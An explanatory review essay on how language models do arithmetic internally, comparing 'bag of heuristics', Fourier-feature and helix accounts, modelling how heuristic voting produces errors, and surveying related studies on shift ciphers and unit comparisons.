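# Do heuristic mechanisms in language models make their safety-relevant reasoning brittle?

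## What was found inside language models that do arithmetic

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. Training sets billions of numerical weights, which encode whatever rules the model uses to answer questions, since nobody writes those rules by hand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the rules. They record the numbers that pass through a trained model, alter some of them, and see how this affects the answer.

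Researchers often use arithmetic as a test case because each problem has one right answer and several known ways to reach it. A *general algorithm*, such as the column addition children learn, is a single compact procedure that gives the right answer for every input of a given kind. A *heuristic* is a simple internal rule that responds to one pattern in the input and favours certain answers, without carrying out the full correct procedure. In 2024 a group at the Technion in Israel reported that several language models do small sums with a *bag of heuristics*, in which many such rules each add a little support to candidate answers and the model gives the answer with the most support.

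The finding has drawn interest beyond arithmetic because developers rely on the same kind of network to recognise a harmful request, weigh the harm against what the user wants, and decide whether to help or refuse. If that judgement also rests on a collection of narrow rules, it may be *brittle*, meaning that its accuracy may drop sharply when the input changes in a way that should not matter or falls outside the range seen in training. This inference has several steps, and the first depends on the arithmetic studies, which do not all agree.

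### From a prompt to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or, in the experiments below, whole numbers. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (32 in Llama3-8B, which Meta released in 2024). Each layer adds to every vector in two steps. First, attention heads copy information from one token's position to another's. Then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, made up of thousands of neurons, works on each position separately. Each neuron compares the incoming vector with a stored pattern to produce a single number, its activation, and then adds a stored output vector, scaled by that activation, to the position's vector.

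After the last layer, the model turns the total at the last position into one score, or *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities and uses them to choose the next token. Because contributions to the total are added together, a neuron that fires for one kind of problem can slightly raise the logits of a few numbers, and the small increases from many neurons accumulate.

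This research relies mainly on two interventions. *Activation patching* replaces a component's internal value with the one it produced on another input. If the output moves towards the other input's answer, the component carried information that affected the answer. *Ablation* switches a component off, by setting its activation to zero or to an average, to see what the model can no longer do. With enough of these tests, researchers can isolate a *circuit*, the subset of components that accounts for the model's behaviour on a given task.

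### The rules behind 226 - 68

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used these tools on Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their running example is "226 - 68 =", which the models read as four tokens. To find the circuit, they ran a model on a prompt like this one and on an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". They then repeated the first run, replacing the activation of a single attention head or MLP layer with its activation from the second. They counted a component as important if the swap made the first prompt's answer, 158, less likely or the second prompt's answer, 38, more likely. They averaged the effect over 100 prompts for each of the four arithmetic operations.

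Very few attention heads matter for arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, three heads serve all four operations, and each copies one token (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the final position. Addition, subtraction and division need three more heads each, while multiplication needs seventeen. The MLPs in the second half of the network do the rest of the computation. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read the answer from the model's vectors, succeeded only at the final position and only from layer 16 onwards.

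Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, found much the same division of labour with a harsher test. In Llama-3-8B, they blocked all information flow between tokens for nearly the first half of the layers, let the last token receive information from the others for just two layers, and then blocked it again. On sums of three numbers, the modified model still solved 99.5% of the problems that the intact model gets right.

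Nikankin and colleagues measured an average *faithfulness* of 0.96 for their circuit, with multiplication lowest at 0.90. To compute faithfulness, they replaced the activation of every component outside the circuit with its average, then divided the right answer's logit by the highest logit of any token. They rescaled the result so that 0 stands for a model with every component averaged out and 1 for the intact model. A value of 0.96 means that the right answer's score stays very near the top score. It does not quite mean that the circuit solves 96 problems in 100, because the model still gets a problem wrong when the right answer scores slightly below the top one.

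The researchers then examined single neurons. Keeping 200 neurons (about 1.5%) in each of the later layers and replacing the activations of the others with their averages was enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of the neurons that matter for one operation are unique to it.

When the team plotted the activations of these neurons against the two operands, many of the plots showed clear bands, stripes or grids. One neuron in layer 24 fires for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the logits of numbers in that band, 158 among them. Other neurons respond to one operand alone, for instance to an even first number, and these often favour no particular answer. Their outputs seem to serve as raw material for neurons further up. From such plots the team drew up five types of rule:

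- a *range* rule fires when an operand or the result falls within an interval;
- a *modulo* rule fires when it leaves a certain remainder, say 2 after division by 5;
- a *digit pattern* rule fires for numbers such as those with 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place;
- an *identical operands* rule fires when both numbers are the same;
- a *multi-result* rule, for division only, favours a small set of unrelated results.

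A program then matched neurons to rules. For each neuron and rule, it listed the prompts that satisfy the rule and the same number of prompts on which the neuron is most active. For rules that favour particular results, it also counted how much the neuron raises the right answer. If the two lists overlapped by at least 60%, the program counted the neuron as implementing the rule. By this test, 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation implement at least one rule.

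That figure deserves some caution because the list of rules is long, with many intervals, divisors and digit patterns, and a neuron may match several. The threshold is also easier to meet for broad rules than for narrow ones. "First operand even" covers about half of all prompts, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would reach an overlap near 50%. The team estimated false and missed matches by hand and chose 60% as a compromise between them.

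The two ablation experiments are stronger evidence, because they test whether the labels predict anything. In the first, Nikankin and colleagues took one rule at a time, set all its neurons to zero, and measured accuracy on 100 prompts that satisfy the rule and 100 that do not, all of which the intact model answers correctly. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on the prompts that satisfy the rule, and by less on the others. The model therefore still solved about two thirds of the problems that a rule covers after losing that rule. The team gives two reasons for this. Some neurons do not fire on all the prompts they should cover, and several unrelated rules contribute to every answer, so the remaining rules can still produce it.

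In the second experiment, the team used each prompt to identify the rules that should apply to the problem. They switched off the neurons that best fit those rules, then compared the damage with the effect of switching off the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply. Switching off the neurons for applicable rules did far more damage in both the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight models. Researchers can therefore use the numbers in a problem to tell which neurons the model needs to solve it.

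A bag of heuristics should show partial damage from losing one rule and heavy damage from losing all the relevant ones. A lookup table of memorised sums would be unlikely to fail according to whether numbers are even or how large they are. But an algorithm could also fail piecemeal if many neurons carried out one calculation together, each responsible for part of the range. The claim that there is no algorithm depends on how one interprets the neurons, and other groups interpret them differently.

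### Waves, clocks and parallel paths

A few months earlier, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) had described addition quite differently in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They took GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, and trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260 until it solved 99.74% of sums it had not seen. Then they read off the answer the model would have given if it had stopped at each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the answer was rarely exact but often within 10 of the right one, and later layers made it more accurate.

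When they plotted what each component adds to the logits along the number line, the plots looked like waves. Fourier analysis, which breaks any curve into regular waves of different lengths, showed that a handful of waves dominate. Some are very long. The short ones repeat about every 2, 2.5, 5 or 10 numbers. For the prompt "Put together 15 and 93", an idealised version of the final score for a candidate answer n is

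score(n) ≈ Σ A(T) · cos(2π(n − 108)/T),

where T runs over the periods and A(T) is the strength of each wave. The wave of period 2 peaks at every even number, and that of period 10 at 98, 108, 118 and so on. All the short waves peak together at those same numbers. The long waves make a broad hump around the right size, and the hump singles out 108. In the model itself, the five strongest waves were enough to pick the answer. The long waves come mostly from the MLPs and the short ones mostly from attention: removing long waves from attention, or short ones from the MLPs, did no harm.

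Zhou and colleagues traced the waves to the model's earlier training on ordinary text. The same network developed no waves and was less accurate when it started from random weights and trained only on sums. Giving it number vectors from a pretrained model raised its accuracy to 100%. These results don't show that addition requires waves. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, whether wave structure appears depends on the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. When every sum fits in one token, several strategies work, and which representation emerges depends on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

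Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, turned the waves into a procedure. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, without extra training, on sums of two numbers below 100. In all three, they found, the vector for a number a lies on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with four circles:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100],

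where C is a matrix that places these nine quantities inside the model's much longer vector. On the circle with period 10, each step of one is a turn of 36 degrees. The number 6 sits at 216 degrees and 8 at 288. Together they make 504 degrees, which is one full turn and 144 degrees, the position of 4, and 4 is the last digit of 14. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains how a small transformer trained on clock-style sums achieves such a rotation. It uses the formulas for adding angles, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, so that products of sines and cosines do the work of addition.

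Kantamneni and Tegmark call GPT-J's procedure for addition the Clock algorithm. The model first represents both numbers as helices. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the matching logits. To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers patched it in place of the real vector for the first number. The real vector raised the right answer's logit by 8.34, the nine-term helix by 7.21, and a polynomial with as many terms by 3.09. The helix therefore keeps most of what the model uses for addition. But on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation x − a = 0, a generic compression of the vector to the same size did better than the helix.

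The third account comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey and colleagues described two parallel paths in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, one that estimates the rough size of a sum and one that determines its last digit exactly. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita list this account among the alternatives to a bag of heuristics in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), though the pairing of a rough estimate with an exact remainder is very close to what Zhou and colleagues saw in GPT-2-XL. Another account is that models work digit by digit. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites evidence of separate groups of neurons for each decimal position, and *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, notes that such groups exist even in some models that read a three-digit number as one token.

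### Where the accounts meet and where they conflict

Much of the disagreement is about level of description. A neuron that fires whenever the result ends in 4 fits a digit-pattern rule on Nikankin's list, and it also responds to one position on Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle of period 10. Range rules correspond to the long-period waves, and modulo rules to the short-period ones.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that connect the two levels. Switching them off cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other MLP neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into separate groups, one for each of the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the outputs within a group add up to a vector that points to the correct position on the circle. The group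 for period 2 has just two neurons, one for odd sums and one for even sums, and both fit the modulo rules on Nikankin's list. Without them, probability shifts to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

The same 28 neurons are also used in calculations with months. When asked what month comes six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only later converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving the relevant internal state from the month question into an ordinary addition prompt, after which the model tended to answer 14 (or, oddly, 114). The model handles weekdays and hours the same way. The neurons' rules therefore serve four different tasks, which makes them much more general than the word "heuristic" suggests.

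Researchers still disagree about how these mechanisms are structured. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of independent rules. They regard Fourier features as a partial view because many other kinds of rule take part, and because Zhou and colleagues worked mainly with a model trained specially on sums. The second objection is now weaker, because Zhou and colleagues also reported the features in models without such training, and Kantamneni and Tegmark, who call those earlier results preliminary, found the helix in two of the models that Nikankin's team had studied. The first objection still stands for multiplication and division, where the helix explains less and nobody has shown that models use a rotation.

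The generality of the Clock algorithm is also an open question. Kantamneni and Tegmark established it for numbers up to 99 but found a sharp break in their data at 100, which they interpret as a sign that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently. Column addition, by contrast, works the same way on either side of 100. For addition, many of the "heuristics" are probably parts of one coordinated scheme that is compact within its range and unproven outside it. For the other operations, the bag of heuristics is still the better-supported description.

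### Steering the neurons and changing the wording

Ablation shows that a model needs certain neurons, but making the model give a chosen wrong answer is a stricter test. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) picked the 320 neurons in Llama3-8B that matter most for addition. Zeroing these neurons reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, whereas zeroing 320 random neurons changed nothing. They then trained a small classifier to predict the digits of the result from the 320 activations and used its weights to rank the neurons for each digit. To turn a result ending in 6 into one ending in 7, they switched off the top 50 neurons for "ends in 6" and set the top 50 for "ends in 7" to their usual activation on sums ending in 7. This worked in 81.4% of cases for the units digit and 68.1% for the tens. For the hundreds, it worked in only 39.0% of cases,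 even with 100 neurons.

Changing a final 0 to a 2 succeeded 95.2% of the time, but changing it to a 4 succeeded only 29.9% of the time. This difference makes some sense if the digits lie on a circle of ten positions, whereas wholly independent digit rules would give no reason for distant digits to be harder to reach than near ones. Du and colleagues suggest a link with the helix but do not test it.

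Du and colleagues also tried Nikankin's matching method and could label only 66 of their 320 neurons, or about 21%, far below the 91%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because they looked only for rules about a single digit of the result. But the gap shows how strongly the share of "explained" neurons depends on the rules researchers choose to look for.

Naganna and colleagues tested whether models use the same neurons when the wording of a problem changes. They gave three Llama models identical problems as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. Llama-3-8B's multiplication was brittle in the plain sense that its accuracy varied widely with the wording, even though the products were the same. Of 2,520 possible pairs of numbers, it got 96.9% right in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in word problems.

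The late layers looked much alike across the three formats, which shared a core of important neurons. The overlap was greatest at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Removing the shared neurons ruined performance, while removing equally many random ones barely affected it. The team then took problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons' activations repaired almost none.

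Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures across formats come from different activations in one shared circuit, not from separate circuits. Their results are good evidence for a shared output stage but weaker evidence for what causes the failures, because the neurons copied from the successful run already hold the answer. The failures may start earlier, when the model determines from the wording which numbers to combine and how. Naganna and colleagues cite a result that suggests this. The pared-down attention routes that Mamidanna and colleagues found sufficient for bare expressions fail on word problems and code.

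The evidence that the shared neurons follow the same *rules* in each format is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. Only 30.6% of them received exactly the same set of rule families in all three formats (53.9% for addition, between 20% and 25% for each of the other operations). Agreement was higher on a looser measure, with a neuron's rule families overlapping by 0.75 on average between any two formats, where 1 means the sets are identical.

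### How far the arithmetic findings reach

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that are small or old by 2026 standards. Most are base models, without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Two of the four models Nikankin's team studied got most problems wrong. With operands up to 300, Pythia-6.9B answered 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions correctly, and GPT-J answered 23% and 9%. The team located circuits using only correctly answered prompts, so its findings for those two models describe the minority of cases the models got right.

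The problems are also narrow. The model must answer in one forward pass, a single trip through its layers, without writing out any steps. Each operand and result must fit in one token, which allows numbers from 0 to 1,000 in Llama3-8B and up to 520 in Pythia and GPT-J. Most of Nikankin's tests kept operands at or below 300. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model that reads numbers digit by digit might work differently, because the column methods people use depend on separating the digits. They also acknowledge that people chose the rule types, and that a neuron with no recognisable pattern may follow a rule nobody has thought of.

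The researchers looked briefly at why the mechanism makes errors, and found that its rules supported the right answer only weakly, not that it had too few rules. They also followed one model through training and found that the rules formed gradually. Beyond arithmetic, they claim only that the finding "could apply to additional reasoning tasks", and they tested none.

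## When a bundle of heuristics gives wrong answers

A model that picks the best-supported answer goes wrong when some other answer gathers more support than the right one. A simple voting model makes this precise. Let aᵢ(x) stand for how strongly rule i fires on the input x, and vᵢ(y) for how much that rule favours the answer y when it fires. The score of y is then

score(y, x) = Σ aᵢ(x) · vᵢ(y),

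where the sum runs over all the rules. The *margin* is the score of the right answer minus the score of its strongest rival. When the margin is negative, the model gives a wrong answer.

An MLP adds up the outputs of its neurons in this way, except that some neurons feed into later ones, so whether one rule fires can depend on whether earlier ones did. An early mistake can therefore affect many later rules.

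### Three coarse rules and one exact answer

This constructed example returns to 226 - 68 = 158, with three rules and made-up weights. A range rule adds 2 to the score of every number from 150 to 180. A last-digit rule adds 2 to the score of every number ending in 8. A modulo rule adds 1 to the score of every number that leaves remainder 2 after division by 3.

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 | Score |
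|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 168 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 178 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 152 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 188 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

No other number scores more than 3, so 158 has the highest score by a margin of 1. Among the numbers below 1,000, the range rule alone leaves 31 candidates, the last-digit rule 100 and the modulo rule 333. Together they leave one, because each combination of last digit and remainder recurs only every 30 numbers. Coarse rules can therefore produce exact answers, so high accuracy on arithmetic is poor evidence that a model carries out a full procedure.

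The same design can produce a tie between the ends of the range, which are exactly 30 apart. If the right answer were 150, the corresponding rules (same range, ends in 0, divisible by 3) would give 5 points each to 150 and 180. A second range rule with different ends would break the tie.

The margin of 1 is also easy to lose. Without the modulo rule, 158, 168 and 178 tie at 4. Even if all three rules work, something else in the model could add 1.5 to 168, giving it the highest score at 5.5.

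### How the right answer loses

Subtracting the rival's score from the right answer's score gives

margin = Σ aᵢ(x) · [vᵢ(right) − vᵢ(rival)].

A rule helps only if it fires and favours the right answer over the rival. The formula allows several kinds of failure.

The model may have no rule that covers the input. In the three-way tie, a mild case, no rule distinguishes 158 from 168. A worse case would be a result that falls outside every range rule.

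A rule may also fail to activate when its pattern is present, or activate on the wrong pattern. Suppose the last-digit rule subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, as children sometimes do, and computes 8 - 6 = 2. It then favours numbers ending in 2, so 152 scores 5 while the correct answer, 158, scores only 3.

Rules that are each sensible can conflict. When the first number is in the 220s and the second is in the 60s, 55 of the 100 possible subtraction problems have an answer in the 160s, so a rule that favours the 160s here is right more often than not. But 226 - 68 is 158, and if the rule adds 1.5 to the score of each number in the 160s, the model answers 168.

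Finally, irrelevant text in the prompt may trigger a rule that shouldn't apply. If the prompt mentioned a price of 168 a few lines earlier, a rule for repeating recent numbers could supply the same 1.5. People who build inputs to make a model fail can search for such triggers.

Redundancy makes all these failures less likely. Suppose there are only two candidate answers, all rules carry equal weight, and each rule independently favours the right answer 80% of the time. A majority vote of five rules is then wrong about 6% of the time, and a majority vote of 21 is wrong about 0.1% of the time. Redundancy also fits the partial damage that Nikankin and colleagues saw when they switched off a single rule.

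The calculation is valid only if the rules fail independently, but in a real model they share inputs. If the attention head that copies the second number to the final position passes on the wrong information, many rules fail together, and adding more rules of the same kind doesn't help. An unfamiliar format or an unusual number could cause the head to make this mistake.

### What the failed sums had in common

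Llama3-8B got about 5% of the test problems wrong overall and 16% of the multiplications. To find out why, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model solved with 50 that it failed. The model might have had too few rules for the failed problems, or its rules might have worked badly, either by not firing when they should or by giving the right answer too little weight.

On average, the failed problems had more associated heuristic neurons than the solved ones, which is evidence against the idea that missing rules cause the failures. Nikankin and colleagues then multiplied each neuron's activation by the support its output vector gives the right answer, and added up the results. The total was only slightly higher for the solved problems. They conclude that the main cause of failure is weak support for the right answer.

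That conclusion needs more evidence. The team measured the right answer's score, but success depends on its margin over the other answers. In the constructed example, 158 has 5 points both before and after the stray vote for 168, so this score would be the same in the success and the failure. Conflicting or stray rules could account for many of the real errors. They might also explain why failed problems had more associated neurons, since more active rules can mean more support for wrong answers, though nobody has shown this. The mix of problems could matter too, because a random sample of failures contains disproportionately many multiplications, which may have a different number of associated neurons whether or not the model solves them.

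Other results suggest that models often have what they need to answer correctly but still answer wrongly. Naganna and colleagues repaired failures by copying activations between wordings, which would not have worked if the output rules had been missing. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that small classifiers can recover the right answer from a model's internal state even when the model outputs a different one. Other classifiers, trained to tell whether the first digit of the output is correct, do little better than chance on early layers but well on later ones. However, a model doesn't always use the information that a classifier can recover, so the classifier results don't show that the model came close to giving the right answer.

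### Familiar numbers and hidden gaps

Nikankin's failure analysis provides little evidence about distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it meets. Its operands went no higher than 300, and such numbers are common in ordinary text. Two models could have identical rules for addition up to a total of 600, with only one having range rules for larger totals. They would make the same mistakes on every addition in that test, but on 450 + 400, one might succeed while the other would have no rule for the size of the answer. A shortage of rules is least likely where training examples are plentiful, so not finding one there is weak evidence about what happens elsewhere.

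Even on familiar ground, a good average can hide a gap. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) examines models that write the digits of a sum from left to right and so must settle the first digit before they have written the rest. The paper's hypothesis is that they look only one column ahead for a carry. In 147 + 255, the hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 9. The first digit of the result is 3 or 4, depending on whether the units produce a carry, and a rule that stops at the tens cannot tell. (They do, and the answer is 402.)

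With two numbers, the rule fails to determine the first digit only when the tens digits add up to 9, and its expected accuracy on that digit is 97%. With four numbers, the units can carry as much as 3, so more totals in the tens column become ambiguous and the expected accuracy falls to 88%. *The Lookahead Limitation* finds that this rule accounts well for the accuracy of Mistral and Gemma models. A tester who saw only the 97% figure would not know that the rule is no better than guessing when the tens digits add up to 9.

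### Neither mechanism settles the matter

A bag of heuristics is not necessarily brittle. It is reliable if its rules cover every input the model can meet, with comfortable margins. A hundred memorised facts are enough to add any two single digits, and column addition relies on those facts. Nikankin and colleagues similarly point out that heuristics can be enough to predict legal moves in board games reliably. Arithmetic is harder because no list of such rules is likely to cover all possible results.

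A compact algorithm can also give wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs. An eight-bit electronic adder uses the same procedure for every input, but it computes 200 + 100 as 44 because its output returns to 0 after 255. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes a small transformer with a similar limit. It learned to add numbers modulo 113, returning to 0 after 112, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. It solved examples it had never seen, but training built the number 113 into its weights. On a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2, the same circuit would answer 14.

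We can therefore infer brittleness from heuristics only if the inputs fall outside what the rules cover or disturb enough rules at once to overcome the redundancy. Similarly, we can infer reliability from an algorithm only if the inputs stay within its range and no other mechanism in the model outweighs it.

### Whether everything is a bag of heuristics

The 113-position network complicates the distinction between a bundle of heuristics and an algorithm. It adds up five waves to single out one candidate, much as GPT-2-XL does with its Fourier features. This sum has the same form as the voting formula, yet researchers regard the network as a standard example of a learned algorithm.

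In the LessWrong post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, Sodium (2024) deliberately argued for a strong version of the view that neural networks consist of heuristics. Sodium defines a heuristic as a local, interpretable and simple function learned from the training data, such as a lookup or a piece of arithmetic. Under this definition, column addition is a bag of heuristics, made of a hundred lookups and a rule for carrying. So is any computer program, since each logic gate in the processor is a simple function, even though the processor as a whole is hard to understand. With no limit on the number of rules or how they combine, the hypothesis fits every possible mechanism and predicts nothing.

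The ambiguity also affects actual neurons. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) searched Llama 3 8B for separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds. In each of ten layers, the study took the 20 neurons that best distinguished the digits at each position, and many showed patterns like those on Nikankin's list. The paper suggests that a "heuristic" neuron may be a rough, single-neuron version of a subroutine for one digit, and so part of a larger structured procedure. The study was small and exploratory and judged the patterns by eye, but its suggestion is consistent with Nikankin's ablations.

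The distinction between a procedure and a bundle of heuristics is still meaningful if it concerns how rules are reused. Column addition uses the same addition table for every column, whereas a set of rules that each cover a range of numbers needs new rules for each new range. The two lead to different errors. A model that relies on separate rules for separate cases should do best on cases that were common in training, while one that carries out a procedure imperfectly should do worse as the number of steps grows, even on common cases. If each step independently succeeds 97% of the time, the model gets a twelve-step problem right only about 69% of the time.

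### Shift ciphers as a test

Common cases are usually also easy, so most tasks can't separate these predictions. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, used shift ciphers to separate them. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 3 turns CAT into FDW. Decoding a shift of n takes n steps backward or 26 − n steps forward, so a shift of 13 takes the most steps when each shift is decoded in the shorter direction. It is also by far the most common shift on the internet, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions.

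The researchers encoded seven-letter strings at all 25 shifts and asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B to decode them. The strings ranged from ordinary words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". Before looking at the results, a reader can say what each kind of mechanism would produce:

- flawless symbolic reasoning gives 100% at every shift;
- a procedure with noisy steps gives a curve that sinks towards the middle and rises again towards 25;
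- memorised cases give a peak at 13;
- a preference for likely outputs gives higher accuracy on real words than on nonsense.

GPT-4's results combined the last three. When it wrote out the decoding letter by letter, its accuracy fell from shift 1 to shift 12, jumped at 13, and recovered towards 25. At shift 13 it decoded 70% of the most probable strings and 26% of the least probable, compared with 53% and 8% at shift 4. In a regression, the frequency of the shift, the number of steps and the probability of the answer each had a statistically significant effect. The other two models showed similar trends.

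Some of the letter-by-letter errors look like a conflict between rules. On shifts of 20 to 23, GPT-4 sometimes took the right number of steps in the wrong direction, as if it had mixed up the backward and forward methods. The preference for likely words also competed with the decoding. A model that has correctly spelled out S, T, A, Z may still answer STAY. This preference causes errors when the right answer is a nonsense string, but it helps when the model has decoded a letter of a real word incorrectly. In 55 of 100 cases with probable strings at shift 13, GPT-4 got at least one letter wrong and still gave the right final answer. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that it also had a memorised route from the coded word to the answer.

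GPT-4 could do the underlying computation, since it was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters. With letters, its accuracy averaged 32% when it wrote out the steps and was zero at most shifts when it answered directly. When the researchers told it to work through the letters but print an asterisk for each one, its accuracy fell to about the level of its direct answers.

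The study is evidence against the model using only separate rules for separate ciphers, because accuracy would then have no reason to fall as the number of steps grows. It is also evidence against the model using only a general procedure, which wouldn't explain the peak at 13. This second conclusion depends mainly on the shift of 13, because other common shifts, such as 1 and 3, are also short, which could explain high accuracy on them. Heuristics could still produce the decline in accuracy if the model chains together rules such as "after A comes B" that are not fully reliable. The decline does suggest that the model reuses its steps, whether or not those steps are heuristics. The percentages describe models from 2023 and 2024 on a single task.

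### A mixture of mechanisms

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz give a philosophical account of understanding that starts from mixtures like this. They say that a model understands a principle when it has a compact circuit that connects many facts, as the 113-position network does. They argue that large models contain a "motley mix of mechanisms", in which such circuits run in parallel with memorised text and shallow shortcuts, with little central control. The output resembles the verdict of a large committee whose members differ greatly in expertise.

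In one experiment, researchers removed the components of a model that matter only for a few particular inputs. The model largely lost its ability to recite text and to answer factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning mostly survived. Studies of syllogisms also found a circuit that processes the logical form correctly, but mechanisms that respond to whether the premises sound plausible can override it, so the model can still give a wrong answer.

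People rely on shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can notice them and override them in favour of a few unifying principles. They think language models deserve less trust because they lack this ability, and even broad success cannot show which mechanisms produced a model's answers. The voting model supports part of that argument, because a sound circuit is one contribution to a sum, and finding it does not show that it decides the result. But shortcuts that support the same answer as the sound circuit widen that answer's margin, so shortcuts reduce reliability only where they support a different one.

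## Heuristics and algorithms in reasoning other than arithmetic

The most informative tasks are therefore those where researchers can test a shortcut against the correct procedure. Several teams have done this, or something close to it, outside arithmetic. Their tasks have right answers that anyone can check, which judgements about harm often lack. The mechanisms they report range from rough cues that compete to determine the answer to a lookup that resembles how a computer program reads its memory.

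### Cues that pull in opposite directions

A person deciding whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m would normally convert both lengths to the same unit. The comparison is awkward because 110 is the larger number but the metre is the larger unit. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda et al., 2026) examines whether language models also convert the units.

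The researchers work in logarithms to base 10. For two quantities with numbers r₁ and r₂ and unit sizes s₁ and s₂, the true margin is

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂).

The first bracket is the number cue and the second is the unit cue. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the number cue is about 1.96 and the unit cue is −2, so the margin is −0.04. The margin is negative because the second quantity is larger, and it is small because the two are close.

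Sasaki and colleagues tested seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The base models compared lengths and masses in metric and imperial units. Accuracy was high when the margin was large and dropped steeply as it approached zero, where the two cues almost cancel out. This drop alone does not show that the models use a heuristic, because a model that converted units slightly inaccurately would also fail on close comparisons.

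To tell the two apart, the team measured how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other, then fitted simple linear formulas to these preferences, each using different information. The table shows the share of the variation that four of the formulas explain for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. "Near the boundary" means the margin is within 0.2 of zero, so one length is at most about 1.6 times the other.

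| Information in the formula | All comparisons | Near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| True margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Number and unit cues, full size | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Number and unit cues, direction only | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The formula in the last row uses only which number is larger and which unit is larger. It therefore gives the same output for 110 cm against 1.2 m as for 900 cm against 1.2 m, although 1.2 m is the longer length only in the first pair. Yet it predicts the model's preferences much better than the true margin does. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that a bag of heuristics describes the behaviour better than exact conversion alone.

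The 0.022 is weaker evidence than it seems. When the margin is almost zero, a linear formula predicts almost no preference, so it would also fail to predict the preferences of a model that compared lengths perfectly and answered with confidence. Pairs that share a unit probably also improve the result in the last row, since the larger number is then the right answer. The stronger evidence is that the model often errs near the boundary, where the direction of the cues still predicts its preferences. Inaccurate conversion would produce errors in both directions.

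The team also trained a method to locate the parts of the model's internal vector that carry the number cue and the unit cue, and replaced those parts with values from two other prompts, one for each cue. When they did this at the last token of the second quantity, the model's answer matched the one implied by the new cues in 87.6% to 95.5% of cases, depending on the layer and the random seed, against 50% by chance. Interventions based on quantities already converted to a common scale also beat chance, but by less. The ranking was the same in the other models and units the team tried.

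These interventions are good evidence that the model represents a number difference and a unit difference, but they are not evidence that it treats them coarsely. The team computed the expected answer by adding the two differences at full size, which gives the true margin. A model that calculated both differences exactly and added them would therefore pass the same test and never make a mistake. The case for heuristics depends instead on the errors and the fitted formulas, and Sasaki and colleagues caution that their methods do not uniquely identify the mechanism.

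### Local rules on a finite board

In the board game Othello, a player places a piece to trap a line of the opponent's pieces, which then change colour. Othello-GPT is a transformer with 8 layers and 25 million weights, trained on random legal games to predict legal moves. It receives only the list of moves, but earlier work had shown that a simple classifier can read the state of each square from the network's internal vectors, and that editing this internal representation of the board changes which moves the network predicts. How the network computes the board remained unknown.

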